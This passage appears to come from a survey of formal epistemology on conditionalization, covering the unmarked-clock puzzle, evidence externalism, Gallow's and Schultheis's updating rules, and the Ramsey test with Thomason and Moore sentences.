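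Taking your own reaction as given can affect how plans compare. Suppose that Horowitz wants you to be right and can always match her choice of salamander to your beliefs. If you are certain that it is red or certain that it is spotted, she will pick that one, and if you are undecided she will toss a coin. A plan to have credence 1/2 in "red" has an expected squared error of 1/4, while a plan to become certain of "red" for no reason has an error of 0. Horowitz thinks that 1/2 is still the rational response, and so that something must be wrong with judging plans by their execution. Taking it as given that your reaction is rational has the further problem that you would have to ignore any evidence that you had reacted badly, because you never do so in the states that count towards the plan.

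Her steps are not equally damaging. If a person's credence has no influence on the facts, and they always follow their plan, then learning U already settles what credence they will adopt, and taking their reaction as given adds nothing. That step matters only in odd cases like the obliging pet owner's, whereas the step from U to learning U matters whenever the person is more likely to learn U in some of the states where it is true than in others. Certainty in "red" is also not obviously irrational in the pet case, since anyone who had it, and knew how Horowitz chooses, would have good reason to keep it.

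Horowitz considers judging plans by what happens when people *try* to carry them out, an idea from an earlier paper by Schoenfield. Suppose a pilot works out that she has enough fuel, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to affect her judgement. She may do better with a plan to distrust any calculation made at that height. Likewise, someone who is always late may do better by planning to leave at 10 if she needs to leave by 10:30. But this standard also supports plans other than conditionalization. A pilot who conditionalized would rely on her calculation, since her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has.

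Horowitz herself proposes that conditionalization is a good *disposition*. We judge dispositions from outside, and for our own theoretical purposes, so we needn't give credit for information the person will lack. Horowitz compares three imaginary people who all think that a certain pet is very probably green if it is a lizard. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green, while Donnie becomes confident that it is blue and so does badly by his own standards. Super-Connie takes into account everything that will be true when she updates, including her own reaction. She will often be more accurate than Connie, but only by relying on things she hasn't learned. Horowitz sees this as the difference between being rational and being well informed.

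Zendejas Medina's view is close to this, as Horowitz acknowledges. But he thinks that people should prefer the plan to conditionalize, while she thinks that they should often prefer to update in Super-Connie's way. Her defence also doesn't rely on any requirement to carry out earlier plans. As a result, it no longer gives people a reason, from their own point of view before they learn something, to want to be conditionalizers. It rests mainly on the idea that one should take account of what one has learned and nothing else, which someone who doubted the rule might also doubt.

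### Doing without a rule

Bacchus and colleagues reject the search for a rule that every rational change of credence must obey. Their central claim is that it is wrong to settle in advance, once and for all, what each piece of evidence will mean. They adapt an example of Teller's, in which two men are to run a race. An observer knows that the runners are equally fast and well trained. She also knows that the second man badly needs to win, perhaps to save his daughter's life, but she has always thought that motivation makes little difference to races. She expects a tie and has a credence of 0.0017 in each man winning. Then she learns only that one of them has won. By conditionalization, she should think them equally likely to be the winner. Instead, she decides that she must have underrated motivation, and thinks the second man is more likely to have won.

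This is sensible, but it isn't clear that the evidence justifies it. If she had given even a 1 percent chance to the idea that motivation would decide the race, she would already have thought the second man likelier to win than the first. Her equal credences mean that she had given the idea no weight, so she has corrected her old opinions. Lewis allowed for this. He described a person who divides her credence among three hypotheses and "none of the above", and then thinks of a much better fourth hypothesis. She would be wise to move some credence to it, although she has learned nothing from experience. Lewis's ideal subject never has to do this, because he made all such discoveries "in his cradle", but Lewis thought that ordinary people would be unwise to imitate him. Rescorla's version of the rule doesn't apply to the race example either, because second thoughts, and not only new certainty,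 affected the woman's credences.

Corrections of this kind do make it hard to tell whether anyone has broken the rule. Bacchus and colleagues point out that if a person's new credence in V differs from her old P(V given U), she can always say that, on reflection, her old credences should have been different. Unless her old credences were definite, the rule excludes very little.

They also claim that a person whose credences break the laws of probability can never become coherent by conditioning and can only "convert" to rationality. That goes too far. Suppose that someone gives each even face of a die credence 1/6 and "even" credence 1/2, but gives each odd face 1/4. If she learns that the number is even and applies the ratio, she will have credence 1/3 in each even face and 0 in each odd one, which is coherent. But conditioning repairs her credences only because the error was in the odd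 faces, which the evidence ruled out. If it had been in the even faces, she would have needed to correct it directly.

Another of their examples comes from Carnap, who in 1952 studied formulas for predicting the next observation from a sample. Each formula has a number that fixes how much weight the sample gets compared with a starting estimate, and Carnap thought it worth considering a number that grows with the square root of the sample size. Suppose the starting estimate for some property is 1/4, and two out of four objects have had it. The formula gives the fifth object a probability of 2.5/6 of having the property, and gives the sixth a probability of 3.5/7, or 0.5, conditional on the fifth having it. But once the fifth object is found to have the property, the larger sample changes the weight, and the formula gives the sixth a probability of about 0.492. Anyone who follows the formula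 is therefore open to a Dutch book. Bacchus and colleagues think this counts against Dutch book arguments rather than against Carnap's formula. The example is at least a fair test of how much the betting argument can prove, because a person might have good statistical reasons for using the formula, and a bookie's profit on a difference of 0.008 is not an obvious reason to give it up.

They also give a counterexample to Reflection. A person who ate spaghetti today is 0.99 sure that she did. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten, and that her credence that she ate it today will be 0.1, because she eats spaghetti about one day in ten. Reflection would require her credence to be 0.1 now. The example refutes Reflection as a general principle, but not Hild's use of it, because his reasoner expects her credence to change through learning, not forgetting.

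Bacchus and colleagues do accept conditioning in one situation. If someone knows how often each pair of values of two quantities occurs, and then finds out the value of one quantity, she should use the conditional frequency for the other. This covers the die under the cup, and also Monty Hall, provided that one of the quantities is the door the host opens.

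## Not knowing what one has learned

The contestant in Monty Hall can see which door the host opened, so once she has a view about his habits, she can use metaconditionalization (conditioning on having learned U). This method is much less useful to someone who can't tell exactly what she has learned.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can fail to know what they have learned. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) defines *evidence internalism* as the view that if U is your total evidence, you always have the evidence that U is your total evidence. *Evidence externalism* is the view that you sometimes lack that evidence. Your evidence here is what it has become rational for you to be certain of. Gallow points out that internalism is equivalent to the claim that the propositions you might learn always form a partition. Externalists therefore accept that lessons can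 overlap, as they did in the cases that caused trouble for the betting and accuracy arguments. Internalists think that a fuller description of each lesson would remove the overlap.

### An unmarked clock

The standard example of such a lesson comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), in which someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. We can number the positions around the face and suppose that she can rule out exactly those more than one step from the true one. If the hand is at 3, she learns that it is at 2, 3 or 4. If it is at 2, she learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, and if it is at 4, that it is at 3, 4 or 5.

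So the proposition "exactly what I learned is that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4" is true only when the hand is at 3. Metaconditionalization requires her to condition on this proposition, which would make her certain that the hand is at 3, even though she can't distinguish 3 from 2 or 4 by looking.

Gallow sets out an argument of Williamson's that she may not be able to tell what she has learned. Suppose she knows the limits of her eyesight, including that she couldn't rule out 5 if the hand were at 4. If she could tell that she had ruled out 5, she could infer that the hand isn't at 4. She would then have learned more than that it is at 2, 3 or 4, which contradicts the description of the case. Williamson concludes that she has learned something without having learned that she learned it.

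He takes a person's evidence to be everything she knows, and works out how likely it is, on that evidence, that she knows that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4. She knows this at only one of the three positions she can't rule out, so the probability is 1/3. On a finer dial, where she can't rule out anything within five steps, the probability is 1/11, and it can be as low as one likes. A person can therefore know something even though, on her evidence, she almost certainly doesn't know it.

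### Odd and even

Plain conditionalization demands less of her, since she only has to condition on "2, 3 or 4". But it misleads her about whether the position is odd or even. Suppose the dial has 60 positions, all equally likely beforehand, so that her credence in "even" is 1/2. When the hand is at 3, two of the three remaining positions are even, so her credence in "even" rises to 2/3. The same happens at every odd position, and at every even position her credence in "odd" rises to 2/3. Looking at the clock therefore always moves her credence away from the truth and raises her squared error from 1/4 to 4/9, as she could have worked out before she looked.

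A bookie who can't see the clock can take advantage of her. He offers a ticket that pays 1 if the position is even and another that pays 1 if it is odd, for 0.60 each. She buys only the one she thinks is worth 2/3, and it never pays. She could avoid the loss by noticing which ticket she wants, because she wants the "even" ticket only when the position is odd. But then she could also work out that the hand is at 3. So the example requires that she can't tell what her own credences are, even from the bets she is inclined to accept. People can usually do at least that, so it is hard to believe that the simple version of the clock describes anyone.

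### A credence that is bound to rise

In the clock example, her average credence in "even" after looking is still 1/2. But plain conditionalization can also raise a credence whatever happens. Take three states, each with probability 1/3. In state 1 she learns "1 or 2", in state 2 she learns "2", and in state 3 she learns "2 or 3". If she conditionalizes, her credence in state 2 rises from 1/3 to 1 in state 2 and to 1/2 in the other two states, for an average of 2/3. Because it always rises to at least 1/2, a bookie can be sure of winning 1/6 from her, as he could from the participant who was going to learn either "green" or "spherical".

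In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow turns this pattern into a method of self-delusion. Someone wants to believe that he is popular, whether or not he is. He asks a friend who knows the truth to show him a red wall and play him a real bird call if he is popular. If he isn't, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fake, using either a white wall under red light or a flute that sounds like a bird.

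Many externalists hold that a person who sees a red wall in normal light learns that it is red, while a person who looks at a white wall under red light learns nothing about its colour and can't tell that anything is wrong. If the same is true of bird calls, the three possible arrangements have the structure of the three states, with popularity as state 2. A popular man becomes certain that he is popular, and an unpopular man who began with credence 1/3 goes up to 1/2. He can repeat the exercise, and each round doubles his odds, so after ten rounds he would be more than 99.8 percent sure that he is popular.

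Nobody thinks that this is a way to find out whether one is popular. Yet the trick with the wall and the bird is supposed to work even on someone who knows all about the set-up. More familiar ways of biasing an inquiry don't work like this on a careful thinker. Salow's example is a person who reads a creationist book in the hope of coming to doubt evolution. If she knows how the author chose the facts, she already expects some that are awkward for evolution, and if they are weaker than she expected, she should become *more* confident of evolution.

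Salow shows that unmarked clocks are enough to produce the same result. The friend sets the hand to 53 if the man is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the man is popular, he learns only that the hand is at one of those three positions, which he already knew. If the hand is at 52, he can rule out 54, one of the two positions that mean he is unpopular, but he gets no evidence against 53. This clock therefore raises his credence that he is popular only if he is unpopular. For a second clock, the friend chooses between 52 and 53 if the man is popular, and between 51 and 54 if he isn't. That clock raises his credence only if he is popular, so looking at both clocks in turn is certain to raise it.

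The link is general. If someone's evidence in some state doesn't settle what her evidence is, then the relation "my evidence here leaves open that I am there" fails to be symmetric or fails to be transitive. It may hold in only one direction, as from the white wall to the red one, or it may not be transitive, as when 52 leaves open 53 and 53 leaves open 54, but 52 rules out 54. Salow proves that a helpful friend could exploit either failure. If neither occurs, then under the usual Bayesian idealizations the credences a person might reach by conditionalizing average out to her current one.

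### Giving up evidence externalism

Salow concludes that evidence externalism is false. He considers the reply that arranging the wall this way changes what one can learn from looking at it, so the externalist's account still holds for ordinary looks at walls. He answers that we can suppose the man has excellent reason to think he is popular, which makes the trick lighting as unlikely as we like. It is then unclear how his look differs from an ordinary one.

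The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reaches the same conclusion using the example of an apple. Suppose you know that he has put a wax apple on his desk if the third and fourth digits of the gravitational constant are both 9, and a real apple otherwise. The digits are 4 and 3, so the apple is real. If looking at the apple could add the fact that it is real to your evidence, your evidence would also rule out that the digits are both 9. You clearly can't learn about the digits by looking at an apple.

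An internalist has to say what the person looking at the clock did learn. Salow suggests, following Robert Stalnaker, that her evidence depends on her best guess about the position. Her guess may be one step off, so the same position can lead to different guesses, but she can tell what she guessed. "My best guess is 3" and "my best guess is 4" can't both be true. The man who wants to be popular then can't seek reassurance without risking bad news, because if the hand is at 52 he may guess 51, which would rule out 53 and reveal that he is unpopular. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* similarly objects that Williamson makes non-standard assumptions about what looks like ordinary observational error, in which a guess at the position is in effect a measurement.

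Williamson is unlikely to be satisfied, because he finds it at least as hard to read the time off his own visual impression as off a real clock. He also argues that if people's evidence includes only how things appear, and they know only what is true in every case with the same appearances, they know nothing about the external world. Salow admits that avoiding scepticism is a deep puzzle, and adds an argument against his own view: rational people can be wrong about almost any subject, and only truths can be evidence, so a rational person may wrongly take something false to be part of her evidence.

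Scepticism seems less threatening if we care about credences rather than certainty. A person whose guesses are right 80 percent of the time can be 0.8 confident that the clock hand is where she thinks it is, and she need not be certain. The harder question for internalists is whether people can always tell what their own guesses and credences are.

### Keeping conditionalization

Externalists who want to keep conditionalization have to explain why a credence that is certain to rise tomorrow shouldn't rise today. One explanation draws on Adam Elga's *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013). On Elga's principle, you should defer to a rational person's credences only after telling her what her evidence is. In the three-state example, your later self may have conditionalized correctly on "1 or 2" without knowing that this is exactly what she learned.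 Once you tell her, her credence in state 2 falls to 0. After being told what she learned, she would have credence 1 in state 2 if it was "2", and 0 if it was "2 or 3". The average of these three credences is 1/3, which is your current credence, so you have no reason to change it now.

Gallow doesn't think this removes the problem. You don't know what your later self's evidence will be either, so you have no advantage over her, and she has all your information and more. In his own example, as in the one with the green sphere, you can learn only one of two things, and either would raise your credence from 1/3 to exactly 1/2. Your later self can reason that 1/2 is the rational credence whichever she learned, so not knowing which it was gives her no reason to doubt it. It is hard to see why you should doubt it if she shouldn't.

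Williamson accepts the consequences. He proves that, given some natural assumptions, one's credence in V on the supposition that one's evidence makes V probable to degree c can equal c in every case only if the possible lessons form a partition. With the clock, her credence in "even" on the supposition that her evidence makes it 2/3 probable is 0, because the position is never even when her evidence does that. He asks why we should expect a theory of knowledge to guarantee that rational people never get into bad predicaments. That is a fair answer if someone happens to look at such a clock, but it is less convincing if he has the clock built to delude himself.

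Keeping conditionalization also means giving up some of the best arguments for it. An abstract for a talk to Oxford's Jowett Society (2018) states that a plan is safe from a clever bookie if and only if it is *transparent* and *reflective*. A plan is transparent, roughly, if the person who follows it is certain exactly what evidence she has, and reflective if she can't use it to conduct an inquiry that is guaranteed to raise her credence in something. Conditionalizing in the three-state example isn't reflective, which is how the bookie makes his 1/6. Conditionalizing on the clock is reflective, because her average credence in each position stays at 1/60, but it isn't transparent, which is how the bookie with two tickets profits.

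The philosopher Nilanjan Das responds by rejecting the arguments. In *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Das (2018) finds that externalism conflicts with any argument from accuracy for a closely related rule. That rule says a person's credences at any time should be some initial set of credences conditioned on all her evidence at that time. According to Schwarz, Das's later work holds that metaconditionalization violates plausible assumptions about how belief should relate to evidence, and that we should therefore reject "instrumentalist" arguments, whether they appeal to expected accuracy or to betting losses. Zendejas Medina and Horowitz also keep conditionalization, by changing what the accuracy of a plan is supposed to show. On any of these views, a rule can be rational even if people who follow it can foresee that it will serve them badly.

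### A rule for people who may misread their evidence

Gallow himself proposes giving up conditionalization and keeping both externalism and expected accuracy. He imagines a person in a room with a screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button changes her credences, which appear on a display outside the room that she can't see. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses the button next to the one she wanted without noticing. The screen stands for what experience teaches her, and the buttons stand for her planned responses. Gallow asks which credences each button should produce, given that she will sometimes press it by mistake.

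Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the lessons that experience might teach her. Write T₁ for the proposition that U₁ is the strongest thing it teaches her, and R₁ for the proposition that she responds in the way she planned for U₁, rightly or wrongly, and so on for the others. When she makes the response she planned for U₁, Gallow's rule gives her the credence

Q(V) = P(V given T₁) × P(T₁ given R₁) + … + P(V given Tₙ) × P(Tₙ given R₁).

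She works out how likely each lesson is, given that she is making this response, and averages over the lessons. Gallow proves that this plan has the best expected accuracy, on a wide class of strictly proper measures, of all the plans open to someone who may make the wrong response. The calculation with x and r in the accuracy argument shows why. She will have credence x in V whenever she makes this response, even by mistake, so the best x is the probability of V given the response.

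To apply the rule to the three states, we need to know how often she errs. Suppose she responds correctly 80 percent of the time. In states 1 and 3 she errs by responding as if she had learned "2", and in state 2 her errors are split equally between the other two responses.

| She responds as if she had learned | Chance in state 1 | Chance in state 2 | Chance in state 3 | New credence in state 2 |
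|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| "2" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| "2 or 3" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/9 |

Her credence in state 2 can now fall as well as rise. The three responses have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and weighted by these probabilities, her new credences average 1/3, her starting credence. This holds in general, because averaging P(T₁ given a response) over all her possible responses gives P(T₁), and likewise for the other lessons. Nobody who follows the rule can plan to delude himself as Salow describes. If she is certain to respond correctly, the rule becomes metaconditionalization, and her credence in state 2 goes to 0, 1 and 0 after the three responses respectively.

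A drawback is that she may be less than certain of what experience taught her. After learning "2" and responding correctly, she is only 2/3 confident of state 2. Salow objects that rules of this kind sometimes forbid a person to raise her credence in a proposition even though she is certain that her evidence now supports it more strongly. Gallow can answer that what experience teaches a person differs from what she may be certain of. In the example, the three responses make her certain of "1 or 2", of nothing new, and of "2 or 3". These overlap, so externalism remains, but it now concerns what she may be certain of and results from her liability to error.

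The rule also accounts for where its inputs come from, which Jeffrey's rule does not. Suppose that a cloth in dim light is equally likely to be blue, violet or green. A person responds as if it were blue 70 percent of the time when it is blue, 20 percent when it is violet and 10 percent when it is green. When she responds this way, her credences in blue, violet and green should be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Jeffrey's rule then updates her other beliefs to match. But Gallow has no advice for a person who might end up with credences that she hadn't planned to adopt in response to any lesson.

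### Planning to follow a rule and following it

Schoenfield's theorem seems to force externalists to give up either conditionalization or expected accuracy. Schultheis argues in *Accurate Updating* that the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The theorem concerns people who *follow* a rule, but a person can only *adopt* one, that is, plan to follow it. Suppose someone looks at a clock that reads 4:05. Her evidence is that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06, but she takes her evidence to be that it is between 4:05 and 4:07. If she has adopted metaconditionalization, she will become certain that it is 4:06, which is false. Externalists think that no amount of care protects people from such mistakes, so they needn't accept that adopting metaconditionalization is best.

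Schultheis nevertheless thinks that the dilemma is genuine. A rule that she calls Accurate Metaconditionalization tells a person to condition on her evidence being U *and* on her having identified it correctly. Let x be the person's credence that she will identify her evidence correctly. If x is 1, adopting this rule is the same as following metaconditionalization, and by Schoenfield's theorem it has a lower expected error than conditionalization wherever the two differ. The expected error of adopting each rule changes continuously with x. So if x is close enough to 1, adopting the new rule is still better than adopting conditionalization, even though the person may make mistakes.

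The clock example shows how close to 1 x has to be. Suppose she identifies her evidence correctly with probability x, and otherwise mistakes it for what she would have learned one step to either side, with each side equally likely. The table gives the expected squared error of three plans, summed over her credences in all the positions.

| Plan | x = 1/3 | x = 1/2 | x = 0.8 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
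| Conditionalize on what she takes her evidence to be | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accurate Metaconditionalization (be certain of the middle position) | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gallow's rule | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0 |

On this measure, Accurate Metaconditionalization beats conditionalization when x is above 2/3. Schultheis mentions models of the clock in which x only has to be above 1/2. Gallow's rule does at least as well as either at every x. Conditionalization matches it only when x is 1/3, so that she is as likely to be right as to be one step off in a given direction. The problem with odd and even also disappears when x is 1/3, because when she takes the hand to be at 2, 3 or 4, it is equally likely to be at each, and her credence of 2/3 in "even" is correct. Conditionalization misled her before because we assumed that what she responded to was fully determined by where the hand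 was, although she couldn't see exactly where it was.

Schultheis doesn't think a rule like Gallow's solves the problem for externalists. She discusses a similar rule, which tells a person to condition on what she *guessed* her evidence to be. If people can be wrong about their evidence, they can also be wrong about their guesses, so they may fail to follow this rule too. This objection is strong against a rule that requires a person to identify her guess and then condition on it, but weaker against Gallow's, because the person with the buttons doesn't need to know which one she pressed. She may still end up with credences that no button should have produced, but Gallow says he has no advice for that case.

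### Is "I learned U" the real evidence?

Several writers have used the clock to connect externalism with error. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, argues that someone in such a case has evidence that she may not be responding rationally. By assumption, her evidence depends perfectly on the position of the hand, but her eyes presumably aren't good enough for her beliefs to do the same. So her beliefs can't depend perfectly on her evidence, and if she knows how good her eyes are, she should take seriously the possibility that she has responded as if she had learned something else.

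If her beliefs *did* depend perfectly on her evidence, the best response to learning U would be to condition on "I learned U". Schwarz suggests that we should then reconsider whether U was her evidence, since "I learned U" seems to fit that role better. If "I learned U" was her evidence, the case would no longer be externalist, because propositions of this form never overlap, and plain conditionalization on it would give the right answer.

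He doesn't think the argument is conclusive. One could say that evidence is whatever the senses deliver, and stipulate that this doesn't include the exact position of the hand. One could also imagine a person who is certain to respond correctly but still doesn't know where the hand is, because she doesn't know what she believes. Both replies are consistent, but the second again involves someone who can't tell which of two tickets she would rather buy.

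If Schwarz is right about error, an ideally rational person who knows that she is ideal never faces a case like the clock, and the norms for people who do face one probably differ from those of ideal rationality. A rule that requires someone to respond to "2, 3 or 4" differently from "1, 2 or 3" is little help to her if she can't reliably do so.

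## Supposing U and coming to believe U

Someone who looks at an unmarked clock learns something about the position of the hand, even if she can't tell exactly what. People also reason from propositions they haven't learned. A chess player considers what she would do if her opponent took the bishop, and a traveller works out how he would get home if he missed the last train. Philosophers call this *supposing*, which means taking a proposition as true for the sake of argument without coming to believe it.

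P(V given U) looks like a measure of how likely V is on the supposition that U is true. Ramsey's conditional bet already suggests this, because the onlooker could price a bet on a six without learning anything about the die. In a footnote that he wrote in 1929, Ramsey extended the idea to sentences with "if". He described two people who argue about whether V will be true if U is, while both doubt U, as adding U "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". In the next sentence he said that they are fixing their degrees of belief in V given U. Chalmers and Hájek, in *Ramsey + Moore = God* (2007), find a different test in each sentence:

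- By the *belief version*, a person should accept "if U, V" if and only if, were she to accept U and consider V, she would accept V.
- By the *probability version*, she should accept "if U, V" if and only if her P(V given U) is high.

Philosophers call both supposing U and coming to believe U the *Ramsey test*, and the two seem to give the same result. If a person conditionalizes, and learning U would teach her nothing else relevant, her credence in another proposition V would become P(V given U).

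J. Robert G. Williams (2010) reports in *Tenable conditionals* that philosophers overwhelmingly accept the ratio as the measure of supposing that something is *actually* true. They use a different measure for supposing how things would have been if it had been true. Someone who knows that a gunman killed Kennedy should accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but may well reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". *The Logic of Partial Supposition* (Eva and Hartmann 2020) explains that the first kind of supposing is usually modeled by conditionalization and the second by *imaging*, a method of Lewis's that moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which U is true. Only the first kind could plausibly match learning, since a person who learned that Oswald was innocent would conclude that someone else killed Kennedy.

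### The deception that Anna never discovers

Anna has a friend, Ben, who is probably honest but would be very good at hiding things if he weren't. She thinks, "If Ben is deceiving me, I'll never find out." Let U be the proposition that Ben is deceiving her, and V the proposition that she never finds out. Suppose that she has

- credence 0.90 that Ben isn't deceiving her,
- credence 0.09 that he is and she never finds out, and
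- credence 0.01 that he is and she does find out.

So P(V given U) is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9, and the sentence she has in mind is reasonable. But if she learns that Ben is deceiving her, she has found out, so her credence in V should be 0.

The example comes from Richmond Thomason, and van Fraassen reported it in 1980 in a review of Brian Ellis's book *Rational Belief Systems*. Such sentences are customarily called Thomason conditionals (Soria Ruiz 2017, *Thomason (Un)conditionals*). They refute the belief version of the Ramsey test. If Anna accepted U, she would reject V, so that version implies that she should reject a conditional she has good reason to accept. The probability version gives the right verdict, because 0.9 is high. But then she can't use the number that makes the conditional acceptable to decide what to believe when she learns U.

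Coarsening at random fails here as badly as it can, because U is true in two of Anna's states and her chance of learning U is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A game-show host could follow a protocol that made two such chances equal, but no protocol could do that for Anna, because her two states differ precisely in whether she learns U.

The gap is narrower, but still wide, if V is about Ben instead of about what Anna will discover. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that Ben is a skilful liar, given that he is deceiving her. Suppose she would catch a skilful liar with probability 0.05 and a clumsy one with probability 0.55. If he is deceiving her, her chance of catching him is then (0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.55) = 0.1, as before. If she does catch him, her credence that he is skilful should fall from 0.9 to (0.9 × 0.05)/0.1 = 0.45.

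In *How to Believe a Conditional*, Mellor (1993) defends the view that accepting "if U, V" is being disposed to believe V if one fully believes U. In his version of the case, a man named Jim accepts "If my wife were deceiving me, I wouldn't believe it." Mellor replies that Jim has the disposition only because he doesn't believe that she is deceiving him. If he came to believe it, he would lose the disposition and reject the conditional. Mellor compares "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, I'm the Pope", which a person would also abandon if she came to doubt that Oswald was guilty. This makes sense of Jim's state of mind. It also explains why Anna can't infer from her conditional and the news about Ben that she will never find out, since the news refutes the conditional. But a disposition that vanishes whenever its condition comes true can't guide learning, so the reply implies that Jim's present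 attitude does not settle what he should believe afterwards.

Soria Ruiz thinks that Thomason's sentences aren't really conditionals. In his example, an employee with very reserved new colleagues says, "If my coworkers hate me, I have absolutely no idea." Soria Ruiz takes this to mean that the employee has no idea *whether or not* they hate him. Ordinary conditionals usually keep their meaning when rephrased, but "My coworkers hate me only if I have no idea" means something else, and "If I know that they hate me, they don't" is absurd. He also notes that the problem disappears in the third person, because if we add to our own beliefs that Alice's coworkers hate her, it doesn't follow that Alice knows.

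He may be right about the English. His reading fits the employee, whose ignorance has nothing to do with whether they hate him, better than it fits Anna, who is talking about how well Ben would hide a deception. However Anna puts it into words, her P(V given U) is 0.9, and so is her credence that Ben is skilful given that he is deceiving her.

### It is raining and I do not believe it

The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining and I do not believe it." These sentences are often true, because people often don't notice that it is raining, but nobody can sensibly assert or believe them.

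We can still suppose that Moore's sentence, "It is raining and I don't believe it," is true. Say that Anna is in a windowless office and has credence 0.3 that it is raining, which is too low to count as believing it. She is also certain that she doesn't believe it. Her credence in Moore's sentence is then 0.3, and she can sensibly think that, given that it is true, she will probably leave without her umbrella and get wet. But if she conditioned on the sentence, she would become certain that it is raining and remain certain that she doesn't believe it, so she would be wrong about her own mind. If a colleague comes in and says, "It's raining, and you don't believe it," Anna should conclude that it is raining and that she *hadn't* believed it until then.

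Logicians have an exact counterpart of this. They represent what a person knows by the set of states she can't rule out, and treat an announcement as deleting every state in which it is false. Suppose you can't tell whether it is raining, so there are two states, wet and dry, and someone truthfully tells you, "It is raining and you don't know it." The sentence is false in the dry state, so you delete that state. Only the wet state is left, so you now know it is raining, and the sentence has become false. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (2010), credit the observation to Jaakko Hintikka, who pointed out in 1962 that saying such a sentence to someone can make it false.

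They call a sentence *successful* if it always remains true when announced, and *self-refuting* if it always becomes false. Some sentences are neither, and some of these look nothing like Moore's. Take "Either neither the manager nor the secretary is in, or the manager is in and either you know that she is or, for all you know, the secretary is in." Suppose all you know is that at most one of them is in, and in fact the manager is. The sentence is true, because you can't rule out that the secretary is in. Hearing it lets you rule that out, because the sentence would be false if the secretary were in. But you still don't know whether the manager is in, so the sentence is now false.

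Holliday and Icard prove that for a single person who always knows what she believes and what she doesn't, every sentence that can fail in this way is a Moore sentence, even if it doesn't look like one. Other kinds of failure appear when there are several people, or when one person lacks this self-knowledge, as people in the clock cases do because they can't tell what they have learned.

Conditioning on U always gives U credence 1, even if U is Moore's sentence. After someone learns U, though, the credence of 1 is in U having been true when the news arrived, and U may no longer be true. Dating the sentence solves the problem for the rain, because Anna can easily believe at one o'clock that it was raining at noon and that she didn't believe it then. It doesn't help with "Ben is deceiving me and I'll never find out", which covers all dates. Anna gives that proposition probability 0.09, but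 she can never learn that it is true. Holliday and Icard connect Moore's sentences with an argument by the logician Frederic Fitch, who argued in the same way that if some truth p is unknown, then "p is true and unknown" is an unknowable truth.

In *Probabilities of Conditionals*, van Fraassen (2024) finds similar statements that don't mention belief. He calls a statement a *strong Moore statement* if it can have positive probability but can't have probability 1. One example, said before someone throws a die, is "Six won't come up, but the chance that it will is not zero." For a person who knows the die is fair, this has probability 5/6. If she conditioned on it, she would be certain both that six won't come up and that it has some chance of coming up. Van Fraassen thinks this breaks a minimal requirement of harmony between credence and chance, though someone with a perfectly reliable report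 from the future might be an exception.

Van Fraassen finds others by assuming that the probability of "if A, B" is P(B given A), a thesis that many philosophers reject. Then "if it's two or six, it's six" has probability 1/2, and so does its negation. The probability that the die shows neither two nor six is 2/3. Since 1/2 and 2/3 add up to 7/6, the probability that the negation is true and the die shows neither number is at least 1/6. But someone who became certain of both would give "two or six" credence 0, and so would no longer have a value for P(six given two or six) from which to judge the conditional. He concludes that conditioning reasonable credences on a proposition with positive probability can make them unreasonable.

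### Ramsey plus Moore

Chalmers and Hájek use Moore's sentences to reduce the belief version of the Ramsey test to absurdity. Their argument has two halves.

1. Consider "If U, then I believe U." Suppose that you accept U and ask yourself whether you believe it. If you say no, you are committed to "U, and I don't believe U", which is irrational, and suspending judgement is irrational for similar reasons. So you would accept that you believe U. By the test, you should accept the conditional now, for every U, which means accepting that you believe every truth.
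2. Consider "If I believe U, then U." Suppose that you accept that you believe U and ask yourself whether U is true. If you say no, you are committed to "U is false, and I believe it." Suspending judgement is again no better, so you would accept U. By the test, you should accept this conditional too, for every U, which means accepting that you believe no falsehoods.

A rational person should therefore think she has the epistemic powers of a god. The first half fails even for a single question. Anna has no idea whether the number of stars in the galaxy is odd or even. By the test, she should accept both "If it's even, I believe it's even" and "If it's odd, I believe it's odd". She should then conclude that she has a correct opinion about whether the number is odd or even, although she has no opinion.

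The probability version avoids this, as Chalmers and Hájek note. Anna's probability that she believes the number is even, given that it is even, is 0, and her probability that U is true, given that she believes it, is her estimate of how reliable she is. Their critics mostly dispute the details. John N. Williams (2012), in *Moore-paradoxical belief, conscious belief and the epistemic Ramsey test*, denies that their argument works but agrees that the belief version is faulty. Leitgeb (2011), in *God − Moore = Ramsey*, thinks one can repair the belief version without numerical probabilities by asking whether V is acceptable *under the supposition* that U, instead of what one would believe if one came to believe U. He regards the belief version as a good approximation to this.

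Leitgeb also warns that the probability version runs into similar trouble if it is read as a test of anything other than supposition. He is right, and the problem extends far beyond Anna's suspicions. Suppose she will either be told tomorrow whether the number of stars is even or hear nothing, and she is almost certain she will hear nothing. Her probability that she will believe tomorrow evening that the number is even, given that it is even, is then close to 0. But if she is told that it is even, her credence that she will believe so tomorrow evening should be close to 1. The same problem arises for any U that might be true without her learning it.

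### Everything that Anna would learn

The reply that Bayesians make to Shafer applies here too. Anna never learns *only* that Ben is deceiving her, because she also learns that she has found out. On her total evidence, the relevant probability is

P(V given that Ben is deceiving her and she finds out) = 0/0.01 = 0.

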